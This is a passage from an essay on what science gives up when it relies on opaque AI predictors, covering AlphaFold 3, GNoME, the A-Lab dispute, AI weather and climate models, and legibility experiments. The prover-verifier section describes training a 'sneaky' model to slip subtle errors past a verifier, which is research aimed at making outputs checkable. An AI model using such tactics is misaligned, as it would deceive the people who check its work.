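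### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the model's code. Other scientists could use the model only on a web server that allowed ten predictions a day and restricted which molecules they could include. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's referees, had asked for the code several times and never received it.

Dunbrack and nine others, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They objected that nobody could verify the AlphaFold 3 paper's broad claims or use the model on a large scale. *Nature* had accepted pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, but the letter's signatories expected that turning it into a working program would take months. They wrote that the paper's level of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". More than 650 scientists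 had endorsed the letter by 16 May, and Undark counted over 1,000 by 28 May.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal accepts that code cannot always be open, and mentioned biosecurity as one consideration. The company had said that a server struck the right balance between access for researchers and its own commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off of DeepMind, was already using the model to look for drugs.

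After the letter gathered more than 500 signatures, AlphaFold 3's developers promised to release the model within six months. Isomorphic Labs announced the release in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, and academics could request the weights.

Competition had put pressure on a custom of disclosure, and the protesters wanted a program that they could run, test and build on. But they did not ask how the network reaches its answers, and hardly anyone else in the dispute did either. Releasing the weights left that unexplained.

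Several groups then built open alternatives. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2 in 2025, which also predicts how strongly a potential drug binds to its target. In October 2025, Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covered another, built by a consortium. Isomorphic Labs, by contrast, announced IsoDDE, its "drug design engine", in February 2026 in a 27-page technical report that contains little about how the system works. The company did not need a journal this time, so no editor or referee could ask for the code.

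Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a benchmark, where the proteins and molecules are most unlike the training data. It also reports that IsoDDE estimates binding strength better than the best physics-based methods, at a fraction of the time and cost. If these results hold, IsoDDE may depend less on remembered examples than the models that Masters and colleagues tested. But outsiders can't run the altered-pocket tests on it to find out.

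Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called Isomorphic's IsoDDE a major advance in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts, but the company does not plan to explain how. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data accounted for much of the improvement and thought rivals could match it with public data. If Corso is right, secrecy will give Isomorphic only a temporary lead.

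Competition has continued to produce open work too. In May, Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* on ESMFold2 and the large open atlas of protein structures that its makers generated with it. At the seventeenth CASP, held in Rome in November, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system runs several predictors at once and picks the best candidate.

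General-purpose AI agents can now also attempt to predict protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) finds that they do reasonably well when they can search the databases, but much worse when they can't. They are also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, so they lack an equivalent of AlphaFold's confidence values.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Materials scientists had a much more useful explicit model in density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics that gives the energy of a proposed crystal. To judge whether a compound is stable, researchers compare its energy with that of every mixture of other compounds that contains the same elements in the same proportions. If some mixture has a lower energy, the compound should tend to break down into it. Compounds for which no mixture has a lower energy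 lie on what researchers call the convex hull.

DFT is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that used a neural network to choose candidates. GNoME generated more than a billion variations on known crystals and estimated their energies. The team ran DFT on the promising ones, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

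GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything already in the databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the new convex hull, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals before. Chemists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. These matches show that some of the predictions are right, but not what share, because chemists happened to make those compounds for other reasons.

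The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence that the candidates were at once novel, credible and useful, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Even a correct prediction of stability doesn't show what a material would be good for.

The stability calculations are also open to doubt. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) note in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* that DFT's errors are typically tens of millielectronvolts per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds count as stable. Laboratories have made many compounds that are unstable according to DFT. By comparison, GNoME's network usually came within 11 millielectronvolts per atom of the DFT result. The network is the opaque part of the procedure, but it probably introduced less error than DFT did.

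### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *Nature* on the same day as the GNoME paper and described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its robots mixed and heated powders, then recorded how the products scattered X-rays. Software compared each scattering pattern with the one expected from the predicted crystal to determine whether the synthesis had worked, and adjusted the recipe if it had not. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, and that the number rose to 43 with some human help.

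In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 compounds and concluded that none were new. Their main objection was that the predictions did not account for disorder. Each element had its own place in the predicted crystals, but in real crystals two elements often share the same places at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides mix. They thought the A-Lab had probably made a known disordered compound in about two thirds of the successful cases. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered forms can be nearly identical, and the software had checked for the target without properly ruling out known substances. The A-Lab had identified a few more compounds correctly, but they were already known.

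A quick check might have revealed the problem. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* describes an automatic search that took a few seconds to find close matches in the main crystal database for all 43 materials. Some matches differ by a swapped element, so a match doesn't always mean that the material is the same, but a chemist can use it to decide where to look.

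The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in a 2026 *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

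The two sides were partly answering different questions. The A-Lab team counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, which is reasonable for a test of whether robots can make an intended material. But that count does not support the original headline about discovery. Correcting that claim took more than two years, and both the critics and the A-Lab team had to reread the X-ray patterns themselves because neither could rely on the software's analysis.

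### Laboratory tests by late 2026

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard, counting a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap.

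Three of the 34 met the standard. A fourth crystallised in a new structure, but not the one the databases rank as most stable. Ten formed disordered versions of the prediction, and 11 separated into mixtures of other substances. Another method might have produced some of the missing compounds, so these failures don't prove the predictions were wrong. The researchers also compared their results with earlier tests, including those by Gautier, Narayan and Prein and their colleagues.

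| Test | Predicted compounds tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16, from one chemical family | 15 formed as predicted, at compositions not reported before |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 sulfides and selenides | None formed |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 from a database | 7 formed, of which 6 were already known |
| Szymanski and colleagues, as corrected | 57 | 36 formed, including partly disordered versions |
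| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 from three databases | 3 new compounds formed in a predicted structure |

Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that Gautier's search may have gone so well because chemists already had well-developed intuitions about that family of compounds. If so, human understanding made the predictions much more productive, and the legibility tax in this case was negative. This is only one study of one family, though. A separate model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula might also help. It put that chance at 20% or less for all three new compounds, and above 50% for nine of the ten that turned out to be disordered.

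Generative models propose new crystals instead of filtering variations on known ones. MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, can produce crystals with a requested property, such as a certain stiffness. The team chose one, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, for a laboratory to make, and its measured stiffness was within about 20% of the target. But the product was disordered, and Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made it in 1971. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) says that combining such models with automated laboratories at scale is an open challenge.

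AI agents may at least make the proposals easier to assess. Pires and colleagues gave a commercial agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, access to a database of about 15 million DFT calculations and asked it for a solar-cell material that nobody had tried. It first picked a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur, then dropped it because the best synthesis would release so little energy that a disordered product was more likely. A chemist can check that argument without knowing anything about the network that produced it. The agent took 4 minutes and 20 seconds to propose a material, whereas testing one in a laboratory often takes weeks.

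### Suggestions, findings and the cost of testing

Predictions about proteins and crystals both test Duede's distinction between suggestions, where opacity does no harm, and findings, where it does. A good record on past cases gives some support to a new prediction, but Duede thinks this is usually less than the justification required in a discipline.

AlphaFold's developers described its predictions as "actionable structural hypotheses" in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, which would put the predictions on the safe side of Duede's line. Some uses fit that description. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that searches for drug-like molecules using AlphaFold 2's structures found about as many good ones as searches using experimental structures. Experiments on the molecules then justified the result.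 But Jumper and colleagues also expected the confidence values to let people use the predictions themselves with confidence. Biologists who do so are relying on AlphaFold's record, and evidently find it good enough. Duede's worry is better founded for altered proteins, where that record is a poor guide.

GNoME fits Duede's safe case almost perfectly, since the network generated candidate crystals and DFT checked them. Although DFT is an explicit model, problems began when people treated the checked candidates as discoveries. Duede's argument also leaves out the time needed for testing. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, testing 381,000 candidates would take about 311 years. An untested candidate does no harm in itself, but testing a long list of them can use up laboratory time that chemists might have spent on better ideas.

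Proteins caused less dispute largely because of this difference in testing. Experimenters have already determined the structure of every CASP target, so the assessors only need to measure how far each prediction is from it. Weather forecasts are even easier to check, because forecasters can compare them with the next day's weather. In materials science, a synthesis may fail just because the recipe was bad, and even when one succeeds, someone has to interpret the X-ray pattern and decide what counts as new. Pires and colleagues observe that the field has no equivalent of a proof assistant.

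A good outside check can also make secrecy easier. Isomorphic Labs can publish benchmark scores and attract pharmaceutical partners while keeping its methods secret, because people can interpret the scores without knowing anything about the system. In materials science, competition encouraged large claims about how many new compounds a system had found, but the teams published much of their evidence. Leeman and colleagues could dispute the A-Lab's results because they had access to its X-ray patterns. Nobody outside Isomorphic Labs and its partners has comparable evidence for IsoDDE.

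## Weather forecasting, 2022 to 2026

The big forecasting centres put neural networks into daily use within about three years of the first competitive ones, even though forecasters already had explicit models of the atmosphere that worked well and kept improving. Biologists, by contrast, had no workable physical model of protein folding to give up when AlphaFold arrived.

### How the two kinds of model work

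A physical forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called the analysis. Satellites, weather stations and aircraft don't measure the whole atmosphere, so forecasters fill the gaps by combining the measurements with a recent short-range forecast. A computer model then divides the atmosphere into a grid. It uses the equations of fluid motion and thermodynamics to calculate how temperature, wind, pressure and humidity will change in each cell over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the day being forecast. For thunderstorms and other processes smaller than a cell, the model uses approximate formulas called parameterizations.

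Small errors in the analysis grow as the forecast runs, so centres produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict a temperature above 35°C tomorrow, forecasters can estimate the chance at about 30%.

In a learned model, a neural network replaces the physical equations. Engineers usually train it on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They give the network the weather at one moment and adjust its weights until its output is close to the weather a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, they run the network repeatedly on its own output, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. A meteorologist can look for the term in a physical model's equations that made a storm turn north, but can't get a comparable explanation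 from the network's weights.

### From experiment to daily use

When ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap for machine learning in 2021, researchers were applying the technology to tasks such as correcting biases and checking observations. In 2022 and 2023 Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind introduced FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, machine-learning models that produced the forecasts themselves and matched or beat physical models on many standard scores. ECMWF began running such models alongside its own in 2023, and that October it launched the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The AIFS became fully operational in February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July.

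In the United States, the National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. That December its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), deployed three global systems. The first is an AI emulator of NOAA's physical global model. The agency made the emulator by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). The second is an ensemble of AI forecasts, and the third combines that ensemble with NOAA's physical ensemble.

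NOAA's AI emulator produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the physical model's computing. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the AI ensemble extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, and a combination of the AI and physical ensembles consistently outperformed either one alone in initial tests. ECMWF reports that its AI ensemble runs more than ten times faster than the physical system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. TechSpot notes that NOAA's savings exclude the energy used for training.

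Neither ECMWF nor NOAA had replaced a physical model with a learned one by November 2026. In May, ECMWF upgraded its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and stopped running four models, all of them learned. It also dropped a separate high-resolution run, but only because the run duplicated one of the forecasts in the physical ensemble (ECMWF, 2026). NOAA shut down a regional model that dated from around 2005 (Wulfeck, 2026, *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model*). It replaced that model with another physical model that has a finer grid.

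### Why forecasters accepted opacity

Forecasters still want explanations. In Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry calls the models a "black box" whose successes and failures nobody can explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says he is "a little uncomfortable" because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right.

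Forecasters use AI models they don't fully understand because they can soon check each forecast against the actual weather. Weather models face a blind test every day against rivals forecasting the same weather, whereas protein predictors face a blind contest every two years. The US National Weather Service publishes online scores of its AI models against observations. Hurricane specialists also compare models with the official human forecasts.

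By early September, Google DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available hurricane model in 2026. Its five-day errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). A paper in *Nature* found that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier two-day ones, giving forecasters about an extra day, as reported in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, the American and European physical ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, while DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). Isaias is only one storm, but the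 season's average errors also favor DeepMind's model.

Scoring has also exposed failures without anyone needing to understand the network. ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks well in 2025 but predicted hurricane strength less accurately than a simple historical average. In August 2026 its developers introduced a statistical correction for the single forecast, which cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. They had not yet extended the correction to the ensemble, and Lowry advised forecasters to stay wary of the ensemble's intensity forecasts for the rest of the season.

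A model's average accuracy is less helpful to forecasters when they are predicting a particular storm. Models can shift a storm's predicted path sharply from one run to the next, and forecasters have to decide whether the shift is real. This would probably be easier if they knew what caused it. The National Hurricane Center blends several models and changes its forecasts gradually, knowingly giving up some accuracy because people planning evacuations need steady advice. Some of DeepMind's lead over the official forecasts may reflect this choice.

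### What still rests on physics

ECMWF made ERA5 by running a physical model, the version of the IFS it used in 2016, over historical observations. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns from that model's reconstruction of the weather, including its mistakes. Most learned models also need a physical model's estimate of the initial weather conditions, and forecasters still have the physical forecast to compare with or fall back on.

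ECMWF measured one effect of this dependence before its May upgrade. For two months of early 2026, its researchers started several learned models from the new version's analysis and compared the results with forecasts started from the old version's. The new version improved the physical forecasts but hardly changed those from FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, and it made those from GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the then-current AIFS worse. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) explain in *Farewell to the external AI models* that the models that got worse were the ones fine-tuned on recent analyses. Fine-tuning makes forecasts more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in the starting state. ECMWF included data from the new version when it trained the next AIFS, and stopped running the four outside models, which were increasingly out of date.

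AI weather models may not always depend on physical analyses and ERA5. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that uses neither. It is trained only on observations, and it processes the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour steps before forecasting. It now runs in real time every day, within minutes of new observations arriving, though it can use only some of the available instruments.

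### Tests on record-breaking weather

A network learns from past weather, so it might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data, whereas the equations of motion still apply. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) describes a test of this on thousands of record-breaking events by Zhongwei Zhang of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and colleagues. They found the hottest, coldest and windiest conditions at each place between 1979 and 2017, then examined forecasts of later events that broke those records. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution physical model.

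The networks underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang concluded that people should not rely on AI alone for high-risk uses, according to heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models*.

Two studies in October 2026 disputed the comparison. The networks in Zhang's test each gave a single forecast, and their developers had trained them to minimise squared error, which pushes a network towards the average of the possible outcomes. If the record at some place is 40°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, the best forecast of the average is 39°C, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. A single run of a physical model gives one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict a record. Testing only on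 days that turned out to be extreme makes the problem look worse, because even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low on those days.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, therefore compared two AI ensembles, Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. They also included a version of the physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since most centres correct their forecasts before issuing them. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

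| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score on heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, uncorrected | Baseline | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected physical ensemble is the fairer baseline for measuring the legibility tax. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was about 12% better than the corrected ensemble's, compared with 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's. The statistical correction also made the physical ensemble about as good as the networks at not missing records entirely.

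In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested how far beyond the records this advantage extends. They measured a record's depth as d = (x − r)/s, where x is the new value, r is the old record and s is how much the local monthly maximum typically varies from year to year. If the old record is 40°C and s is 2°C, a temperature of 43°C has a depth of 1.5. They compared forecasts for 2022 from four AI ensembles and ECMWF's physical ensemble, made two to ten days ahead.

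The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every depth and lead time. For heat, their advantage grew with depth, partly because the physical ensemble overestimated the probability of very deep records. All the advantages shrank at longer lead times, and for wind they also shrank with depth. Zhang's team had told Physics World (2026) that they suspected ensembles would have similar trouble with extrapolation. The new results are good evidence against this for temperature, but the question is more open for wind. Both studies cover a single year.

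Van Velthoven and colleagues also found a weakness in the outside check. When they rescored single forecasts from 2020, the ranking of the models could reverse depending on whether they used ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. Both come from versions of the same physical model, so the scores depend partly on explicit physics. Wessel and colleagues repeated their comparison using weather station measurements, and the networks still scored better.

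### Small errors and impossible weather

The strongest hurricanes are also rare in the training data, and a small error in the starting state can grow until the forecast puts a storm on the wrong coast. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Fudan University tried to account for this growth by adding methods from atmospheric dynamics to the FuXi network. They calculated which small changes to the starting state were most likely to alter a typhoon's path, then ran the network from starting states with those changes. Xinhua's *AI-powered system increases accuracy in predicting typhoon tracks* (2026) reports tests on 62 typhoons. The system roughly matched the leading operational systems at 24 hours and did better at up to five days, using 31 forecasts instead of 51. These tests measured track accuracy, and a network could do well on them without amplifying small errors at the rate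 a real atmosphere would.

Neural networks can also forecast physically impossible weather, such as negative rainfall. To prevent this, ECMWF added layers to its AIFS model that keep certain outputs within physical limits. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that these physical constraints substantially improved the model's rain forecasts.

The first networks also produced maps that smoothed out the small features of real weather. Ensemble versions preserve more of this detail because their developers train them to represent the range of possible outcomes.

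### Climate projection

Scientists will have to wait decades to check a projection of rainfall in 2080 against observations, and the projection concerns an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide than any in a learned model's training data. In *AI and climate modeling update* (2026), a climate scientist who writes as Gavin on the blog RealClimate explains what learned models would need to do to be useful under those conditions.

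Learned climate models, called emulators, should respond sensibly to changes absent from their training data. The benchmarking project AIMIP tests this by raising ocean temperatures everywhere by the same amount. The emulators had forecast well over short periods, but their responses to the warmer ocean varied widely and were mostly unreliable. Some learned models also fail to conserve energy under such a change.

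Gavin attributes the failure to correlations in the training data. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network learns to predict little change. If scientists suddenly raise the ocean temperature in a physical model, the air above it warms, but a network given the same change tends to keep the air near its old temperature. One suggested remedy is to train emulators on physical simulations with large, nearly random changes in ocean temperature, which would make it harder for a network to learn persistence in place of cause and effect.

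Climate scientists also want a model to show how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, reproduce past climates such as the last ice age, and help explain why the climate changes. Gavin finds that no current emulator can do these things. Scientists trust emulators for narrower jobs, such as running many variations of a scenario, because they can check the results against the original physical model. Much of the outside check on climate projections therefore has to come from the physical model.

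Hybrids keep the equations for the large-scale flow but replace some of the parameterizations with neural networks, so scientists can still inspect most of the model. But so far they do not meet the demand either. Gavin describes most of them as experimental and slower to arrive than expected, partly because it is hard to connect networks to old Fortran code. The learned parts also crash or give nonsense more often than the formulas they replace.

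AI has been more useful to climate modellers as a programmer. In August 2026 Koldunov and colleagues showed that AI agents could quickly translate a complete ocean model into a modern programming framework that runs on the fast chips used for AI. Similar translations by hand had taken years and cost millions of dollars. Because the translated model keeps its physics, AI can also make explicit models cheaper to run, which reduces the pressure to replace them.

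### Competition and skill

Technology companies led the shift to AI forecasting. They built most of the networks that impressed forecasters in 2022 and 2023, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues credit those networks with inspiring the AIFS. NOAA built its first global AI system from a Google DeepMind model. The national weather services of Germany and Canada now run their own learned models. Lowry thinks hurricane forecasting has improved as much in a year as it previously would have in ten.

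But forecasting is not much like the winner-take-all race in the worked example. ECMWF put forecasts from the companies' models on its own website, and the companies released the models for others to test. Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it was making its latest cyclone model open source too. An agency that waited a year for more evidence would have lost some accuracy, but no rival could have shut it out by moving first.

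Forecasters seem to have chosen which models to keep by their skill. ECMWF dropped the well-known outside models once they fell behind, and the National Hurricane Center began adding DeepMind's model to its blended guidance in 2026, after a season in which it had done very well. Cost also mattered, and the head of NOAA praised the agency's new models for lower computing expenses as well as better accuracy and speed. Competition probably brought the change forward by several years, but the networks scored so well that forecasters would have found them hard to refuse anyway. Forecasters customarily wanted to know why a forecast was right, but no rule required it, and because forecasts were scored frequently, there was almost no penalty for using an opaque model.

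Cost is now the more likely threat to the physical models. NOAA's physical global model uses over 300 times as much computing per forecast as its AI emulator. Agencies can justify the expense while learned models still rely on physical models for their starting analysis and training data. If ECMWF's observation-only prototype matches the AIFS, that expense will be much harder to justify for daily forecasts, though climate scientists will still need the physical equations.

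## Experiments on the cost of legibility and of opacity, 2023 to 2026

In weather forecasting and structural biology, opaque predictors and explicit models differ in age, budget and training data as well as in legibility, so comparing them shows only roughly what people give up for legibility. Researchers can control the other differences better in small experiments. Since 2023 they have used school mathematics, chess and simulated planets to measure the losses from requiring legibility and from doing without it.

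### Training a model to write checkable solutions

The legibility tax of 20 percentage points comes from an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. They first took a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that had trained on some human-written mathematics, and trained it further on grade-school problems. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it earns more reward, and rewarded only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several different ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible.

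OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on a heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

To keep the solutions readable, the team trained a prover against a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computing in its original training. They split the problems so that the two models never trained on the same ones. Training went in rounds, and both models returned to their original weights at the start of each:

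1. The verifier learns to score solutions, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from earlier provers.
2. The prover attempts each problem in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The team adds the new solutions, including the successful deceptions, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

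The sneaky role forces the verifier to get better at spotting mistakes. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75 for the father's age, an error a hurried reader could easily miss.

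After several rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's. The prover gained half as much accuracy as it would have from training on correct answers alone, and this shortfall is the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues thought this might overstate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible, because the same text had to serve as the model's working and as its explanation. They could also have stopped the accuracy-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. Their measure of legibility is narrow, since a 45-second check doesn't show that a contractor could explain the solution or build on it.

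### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee used much smaller models to test the split between solver and rewriter that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The rewriter, or translator, earned reward for a convincing rewrite that kept the solver's answer, but lost reward if it made a wrong answer convincing. As before, a sneaky version tried to fool the verifier.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A single model that Kim and Lee trained for both jobs, much as Kirchner's team had done, got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee note that this model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of the gap.

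The tax almost disappeared, partly because the translator is designed to copy the solver's answer and so cannot be much less accurate than the solver. The harder question is whether people find its rewrites easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test this on people, but they noticed that the rewrites became shorter and more structured during training.

They call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. A faithful translator could therefore write a valid argument unrelated to how the solver reached its answer. Such an argument would be fine for a mathematician, but not for a rejected borrower who wants the lender's actual reasons.

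Separating the jobs also replaces some of the loss in accuracy with extra computation. If the rewrite is as long as the original solution, the system has to write roughly twice as much, which is a tax of about 100% by Leike's measure. A shorter rewrite would require less extra computation.

Neither experiment shows whether models in ordinary use become harder to follow as they improve. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models working on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They cut each piece off at many points, gave the beginning to a much weaker model, and recorded how often it finished the problem correctly.

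More accurate models tended to help the weaker ones less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of the 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and the least helpful model had only middling accuracy. The models also came from different companies with different training methods, so the correlation doesn't show that greater accuracy made them less legible.

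Some of the more helpful models wrote much longer responses. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second for helpfulness, wrote an average of 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, over eight times as many as the most concise model. The helpfulness ranking stayed broadly similar after Roytburg and colleagues corrected for length, so length alone did not explain it.

### Chess engines that weaker partners can follow

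People should also be able to build on a legible result, and chess provides a way to test this. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, count a strong player's move as interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. Ordinary chess engines often fail this test because people who take their advice don't know how to continue.

The researchers paired strong chess engines with Maia, a network that imitates online players at about the 20th percentile of skill. The opposing team paired Maia with Leela, an open-source engine modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. In one format, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays, and the partners cannot consult each other. In the other, called "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses the move.

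Hamade and colleagues built three engines for these games. The first picks the move with the best average result across the possible players of the next two turns, given Maia's probable moves. The second is a version of Leela with extra training in mixed teams. The third searches ahead using only Maia's evaluations of positions.

All three engines beat Leela in both the coin-toss and hand-and-brain formats. The engine that planned for the coin tosses did best in the coin-toss format, scoring 66.5% with draws counted as half a win, but it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. The engine based on Maia's judgement scored 60% at hand and brain but about 0.5% at ordinary chess.

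The coin-toss engine's advantage came from its weak partner, which made better moves than Leela's partner did. The engine's own average move reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But its partner's average move reduced that chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. This gain of 0.84 points per move was four times the loss on the engine's own moves.

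So legibility does not always reduce performance. It weakened the strong engine when that engine played alone, but it improved the results of a mixed team. If these averages stayed the same when the strong partner played a larger share of the moves, the coin-toss engine would remain ahead until that share reached 80%, where the loss of 0.21 × 0.8 equals the gain of 0.84 × 0.2. The averages would probably change, so 80% is only an illustration. The same reasoning applies to research. Legibility helps in what Humphreys called the hybrid scenario, where people do much of the later work, but as machines take that work over, the benefit disappears and only the loss in performance remains.

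However, some of the engines' advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, not from legibility. Setting traps has no obvious counterpart in explaining a scientific result. The experiments also involved no humans. When the researchers replaced the standard Maia with imitations of 23 individual players, the coin-toss engine's median score fell to 53.3%, though it still clearly won with 18 of them.

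The engines also had to suit their particular partner. The researchers weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it was about as strong as Maia, and found that engines built to play with Maia lost when paired with Stockfish instead. Two partners can be equally weak but find different moves easy to follow. A small AI model may therefore be a poor stand-in for a human reader, even though using one worked for Kirchner and colleagues.

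### A network that predicted orbits but not forces

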